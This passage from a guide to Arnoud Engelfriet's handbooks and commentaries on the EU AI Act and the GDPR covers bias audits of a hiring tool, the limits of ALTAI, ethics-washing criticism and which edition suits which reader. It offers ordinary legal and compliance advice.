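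The reviewer should record the counts, the period, the vacancies, the software version and how many applicants did not state their sex. The Australian government's *5. Fairness* also recommends documenting the chosen definition of fairness and the reasons for it. This is good practice in Europe too, because a tool can meet one definition, such as equal selection rates, without meeting another, such as equal treatment of equally qualified applicants.

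To find where the gap arises, the reviewer next compares the tool's ranking with the recruiters' final choices, checks whether equally qualified men and women get similar scores, and looks for factors that stand in for sex, such as career breaks or part-time work. The employer should send the vendor the figures and ask for its own test results. If nobody can explain the gap, the employer should suspend use of the ranking and record in the file who decides when to resume. From December 2027, the AI Act will require an employer that has reason to believe the tool endangers people's fundamental rights to suspend its use and inform the vendor and the authority.

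Testing for bias by ethnic origin or disability is legally harder than testing for bias by sex. Sex is ordinary personal data under the GDPR, but ethnic origin and disability fall into the special categories that organisations may not normally process. The AI Act makes a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias, with strict safeguards. The reviewer should read the exception's current wording before collecting such data.

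Chapter 7 also covers accessibility. Selection rates can miss accessibility problems, because a blind applicant who cannot complete the online form is never ranked and so is not counted in them.

### Environment and accountability (chapters 8 and 9)

Engelfriet described ethical compliance to TechTarget as ensuring that AI systems do not perpetuate bias or cause physical harm. The Guidelines cover much more, and chapter 8 follows them in discussing carbon footprints, social impact and democracy. Almost all of this is voluntary for the employer. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but a company that uses a ranking tool has no such duty. It can reasonably do no more than ask the vendor for an energy figure and record the answer as voluntary.

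The question about lost skills deserves more time because recruiters who spend two years accepting rankings may become worse at judging applications themselves. Their oversight would then do little to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR or the AI Act.

The requirements in Chapter 9 have a firmer basis in law. Under the GDPR, an applicant can complain to the regulator and claim compensation for damage caused by a breach. The reviewer should check that the employer could reconstruct a decision made six months ago, and that a rejected applicant's complaint would reach someone who can reverse the rejection.

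### The limits of a checklist

The ALTAI web tool produces a chart of how well the organisation thinks it meets the seven requirements, with recommendations. The High-Level Expert Group on AI does not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets those requirements. Completing ALTAI also does not establish conformity with the AI Act, and it produces none of the documents that the vendor of a high-risk tool needs, such as a signed EU declaration of conformity.

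Another weakness is that many of ALTAI's questions are about whether a procedure exists. One is whether the organisation has a strategy or set of procedures to avoid unfair bias. The employer in the hiring example could truthfully answer yes while shortlisting women at 0.6 times the rate of men. The reviewer should therefore attach the latest result to each yes answer.

Critics have a broader complaint, that the Guidelines are a form of "ethics washing", in which companies and governments adopt agreeable principles to look responsible and delay binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group and one of the best-known critics, wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that industry had dominated the group, and that the group had dropped the "red lines" he had helped to draft, which would have ruled out uses such as social scoring and autonomous weapons.

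Metzinger also partly answered the criticism, calling the Guidelines the best in the world on the subject despite their faults. Legislators then did much of what he had wanted. The AI Act bans social scoring and turns several of the group's recommendations into duties for high-risk systems, although it does not cover military uses. The Guidelines therefore did not prevent binding rules in the EU, and may have helped prepare them.

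The objection is still strong against an individual company that advertises a completed ALTAI. The results are confidential to the organisation that fills it in, which probably encourages honest answers but prevents applicants and customers from checking them. A company that wants outsiders to believe its assessment would have to publish the test results or let an independent auditor see them.

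## Choosing between the editions and Engelfriet's Dutch books

The revised edition of *AI and Algorithms* is the better choice for anyone buying now, since it costs €49.95 at Wristers, the same as the first edition in ICTRecht's shop. Readers who already have a 2024 copy can still use it for subjects that depend less on the wording of the AI Act, such as how to detect bias. People who plan to take the CAICO course don't need to buy the book, because the course fee includes a copy.

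### What the revised edition adds

The publisher's description at Wristers lists several new tools without explaining them. Their purpose is mostly clear from the laws and standards they are based on.

A risk-classification flowchart turns the AI Act's tests into yes-or-no questions: whether the software is an AI system, whether its use is prohibited, whether it is high-risk, and whether an exception applies. It is most useful in an organisation where several people have to classify dozens of systems in the same way. Engelfriet and Takens published their flowchart before the 2026 amendment, so readers will have to correct the branches on prohibited uses and product safety themselves.

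A Use-Case Card briefly describes one use of one AI system. The name probably comes from a template that Isabelle Hupont and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed in 2023 for recording what an AI system is meant to do and who is involved. The cards help classify systems because a system's risk class depends largely on its intended purpose. An employer that uses the same chatbot to write a staff newsletter and to rank job applicants would fill in two cards, and only the second would describe a high-risk use.

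The quality-management checklists are presumably meant to help with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a documented quality management system. The article lists thirteen elements, including a strategy for complying with the Act, testing procedures, data management and a division of responsibilities among staff. A vendor can use a checklist to find out which of these it lacks.

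A post-market monitoring plan sets out how a provider will collect and analyse data on a high-risk system after selling it, as Article 72 requires. The vendor of a hiring tool might ask its customers for shortlisting figures every quarter and decide in advance how large a gap between men and women would trigger an investigation. Customers should read the plan too, since they will have to supply much of the data.

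The quality-management checklists and monitoring plans are mainly for providers. An employer that only buys a hiring tool will get more out of the flowcharts and cards, and perhaps the book's advice on governance, which covers mapping roles, setting up ethics boards and running maturity assessments. Mapping roles means recording whether the organisation is the provider or the deployer of each system and who inside it is responsible. An ethics board advises on legal uses that staff or customers may object to. A maturity assessment rates how well developed an organisation's procedures are, typically on a scale from improvised to routine. The AI Act doesn't require an ethics board or a maturity assessment, and a small company can probably do without both.

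The revised edition also covers the use of general-purpose AI systems, which matters most to a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model. Such a firm has to get enough information from the model's maker to document its own tool.

Finally, the book shows readers how to align their work with three frameworks from outside the AI Act:

- ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by management. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets them. The certificate concerns the organisation's management and does not replace the conformity assessment of a particular high-risk system.
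- The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) dates from January 2023. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. It is mainly of use to companies with American customers or parent companies, which may already organise their risk files this way.
- The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) makes large companies report on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, which can include the energy their AI systems use and the effects on their staff. In February 2026, four months after the revised edition came out, the EU limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Many readers who had expected to need this part of the book no longer do.

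A company that already uses one of these frameworks can reuse its risk assessments and audit records for the AI Act. A company that uses none of them should start with the Act, because only the Act carries fines.

### The Dutch version, *AI en Algoritmen*

*AI en Algoritmen*, also by Engelfriet and Takens, is the Dutch version of the revised handbook. The bookseller Jongbloed lists it in its *Juridisch* catalogue at the same price as the English version, with a description that closely follows the English one. Wristers offers the revised edition in both languages.

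The English version probably came first. When ICTRecht published the handbook in January 2024, its Dutch shop sold the English text, and no Dutch edition from that year has turned up. Boekhandel Douwes, a bookshop in The Hague, almost certainly lists the first edition as Dutch by mistake, since the listing has the English edition's ISBN and an English description. Jongbloed's catalogue calls *AI en Algoritmen* a "geheel herziene editie" (fully revised edition), which might suggest an earlier Dutch one, but the publisher may have translated the same phrase from the English description.

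The catalogues name no translator, and it is unclear whether the Dutch text is a straight translation or was written alongside the English. For most buyers the legal vocabulary matters more. The Dutch text of the AI Act calls a provider an *aanbieder* and a deployer a *gebruiksverantwoordelijke*, a word few people would guess from the English. Someone who writes policies or contracts in Dutch needs these terms and is more likely to find them in the Dutch version.

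### Commentaries and GDPR books

Engelfriet's *The Annotated AI Act* (2024) is a legal commentary that explains the AI Act article by article. ICTRecht announced the first edition for July 2024, "as soon as the AI Act has been officially published", so unlike the 2024 handbook, it could follow the final text. A new 450-page edition followed on 1 October 2025. According to Wristers, it has 168 literature references, identifies open issues, and connects the Act to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's general scheme for product safety law.

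The contents list of Engelfriet's *The Annotated AI Act Edition 2025/26* suggests how much help to expect on each topic. The definitions in Article 3 take up 39 pages and the prohibited practices in Article 5 take up 14. Article 6, on which systems are high-risk, has only five pages, although the list of high-risk uses in Annex III has another twelve. Article 72, on post-market monitoring, has two, so a vendor who has to write a monitoring plan may find more in the handbook, even though the commentary is longer and costs twice as much.

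*De AI Act* appears to be the Dutch version of *The Annotated AI Act*. Wristers offers the commentary in Dutch and English, and lists *De AI Act* under Engelfriet's name at €99, the same price as *The Annotated AI Act*. ICTRecht's factsheet, also called *De AI Act*, is a separate publication that only introduces the law.

Engelfriet's two main books on the GDPR differ in a similar way, since one is a practical handbook and the other a commentary. The handbook, *Handboek AVG Compliance in de praktijk* by Engelfriet, Chew-Meij and Kager, has templates and step-by-step plans for the main privacy documents, processes and obligations, according to ICTRecht's *Books*. The Dutch public library catalogue describes it as a detailed treatment of every article of the GDPR, but that description fits the commentary better.

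The commentary is *De Algemene Verordening Gegevensbescherming*. Wristers lists a 2023/24 edition at €98. ICTRecht describes a book that also covers the GDPR's connections to the AI Act and the Data Act, an EU law on access to data from connected products. That may well be a newer edition, so buyers may want to ask for the date before ordering. They may also want to check the author, because the legal scholar Bart van der Sloot has written an introduction to the GDPR with the same title.

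| Book | Language | Form | Scope | Readers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI and Algorithms*, revised edition | English | Handbook, 301 pages | AI Act and ethics in practice | Compliance staff, product managers, engineers, policy makers | October 2025 |
| *AI en Algoritmen* | Dutch | Handbook | Same as the English version | Lawyers, compliance specialists, product managers | 2025/26 |
| *The Annotated AI Act* | English | Commentary, 450 pages | AI Act, article by article | Lawyers, academics, compliance staff, policy makers | October 2025 |
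| *De AI Act* | Dutch | Probably a commentary | AI Act | Probably the same as for the English version | Not listed |
| *Handboek AVG Compliance in de praktijk* | Dutch | Templates and step-by-step plans | GDPR in practice | Probably privacy officers | 2021 |
| *De Algemene Verordening Gegevensbescherming* | Dutch | Commentary | GDPR, article by article | Probably lawyers and privacy specialists | 2023/24, perhaps later |

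Wristers also sells two of Engelfriet's more general books, *ICT en recht* (€69.76) and *Van artificial intelligence tot zoekfunctie* (€46.50), but lists only their titles and prices. Judging by the titles, the first is about IT law in general and the second may be an alphabetical guide, since its title runs from "artificial intelligence" to "zoekfunctie" (search function). Neither title mentions the AI Act, so a buyer with an AI compliance problem may want to check the contents first.

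### A product manager outside the Netherlands

The revised English edition of *AI and Algorithms* is the best choice among Engelfriet's books for a product manager at an American company that has no EU office and wants to sell a hiring tool to European employers. The AI Act still applies to the company as a provider, and from December 2027 it will need an authorised representative in the EU before it can sell the tool. The edition suits this manager because its new tools help with quality management and monitoring, which the manager has to set up, and because the company may already use the NIST framework.

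An American buyer may well come across the American printing from Technics first, but it contains the 2024 text. The manager should instead ask for ISBN 9789083567822 and check each duty against the amended Act before putting it into a product plan.

Engelfriet's GDPR books are only useful to people who read Dutch. ICTRecht also sells *European Data Protection*, an English textbook by others for the CIPP/E privacy certificate. It covers the GDPR and transfers of personal data to the United States. An American vendor that stores European job applications on its own servers will need to know about both. None of these books replaces advice on employment law in the country where the vendor's customer is hiring.

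### A Dutch privacy officer

A privacy officer at a Dutch supermarket chain who has to review the same tool already knows the GDPR but still has to learn the AI Act. If the officer buys only one book, it should be *AI en Algoritmen*.

The *Handboek AVG* may still save time on the paperwork, but the 2021 edition predates the AI Act and all the rulings on automated decisions and coded data that matter most for a hiring tool. Borrowing it from a public library makes more sense than paying €46.50. The officer can take a template's structure from the book and its legal content from the regulator's current guidance.

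Dutch law has also changed since then. The *Verzamelwet gegevensbescherming* of 10 June 2026 amends the Uitvoeringswet AVG, which covers matters the GDPR leaves to member states, such as when a fully automated decision is allowed without the person's consent. Before the amendment, Article 40 of the Uitvoeringswet allowed some such decisions where a legal obligation or a public task made them necessary, but not if they were based on profiling, so it could not have justified an automatic ranking of applicants. An officer who relies on a national rule in either GDPR book should look up its current text and check whether the amendment has taken effect.

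The GDPR commentary is worth buying only if the officer regularly has to argue about what particular provisions mean, for example with a vendor who insists that Article 22 does not apply to its tool. Otherwise, borrowing a library copy or asking a lawyer is enough.

### A lawyer interpreting one article of the AI Act

A lawyer may have to advise a vendor on whether its tool falls under the exception in Article 6(3) because it only prepares an assessment that a recruiter then makes. The lawyer needs *The Annotated AI Act* for this, or probably *De AI Act* if the opinion is in Dutch, rather than the handbook.

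The lawyer should start with the current text of the article, because Engelfriet's commentary dates from October 2025 and may explain wording that the July 2026 amendment changed. Next, the lawyer can use the tables at the back of the commentary to find the article's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble. Recitals do not create duties of their own, but courts use them to work out an article's purpose. The lawyer can then turn to the commentary on Article 6 and follow its references.

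A Dutch lawyer should also compare the Dutch and English texts of the article. All official language versions of an EU law have equal authority, and the Court of Justice does not rely on one version alone. If "preparatory task" seems broader in one language, the lawyer has to argue from the purpose of the rule.

One commentary is rarely enough for a disputed point. Engelfriet is a single author whose own firm publishes the book, and the other side may cite someone who disagrees with him. The bookseller Managementboek lists *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a commentary by another author that also follows the order of the Act. If the two commentaries differ on Article 6(3), the lawyer should tell the vendor that the point is unsettled and that relying on the exception carries a risk.
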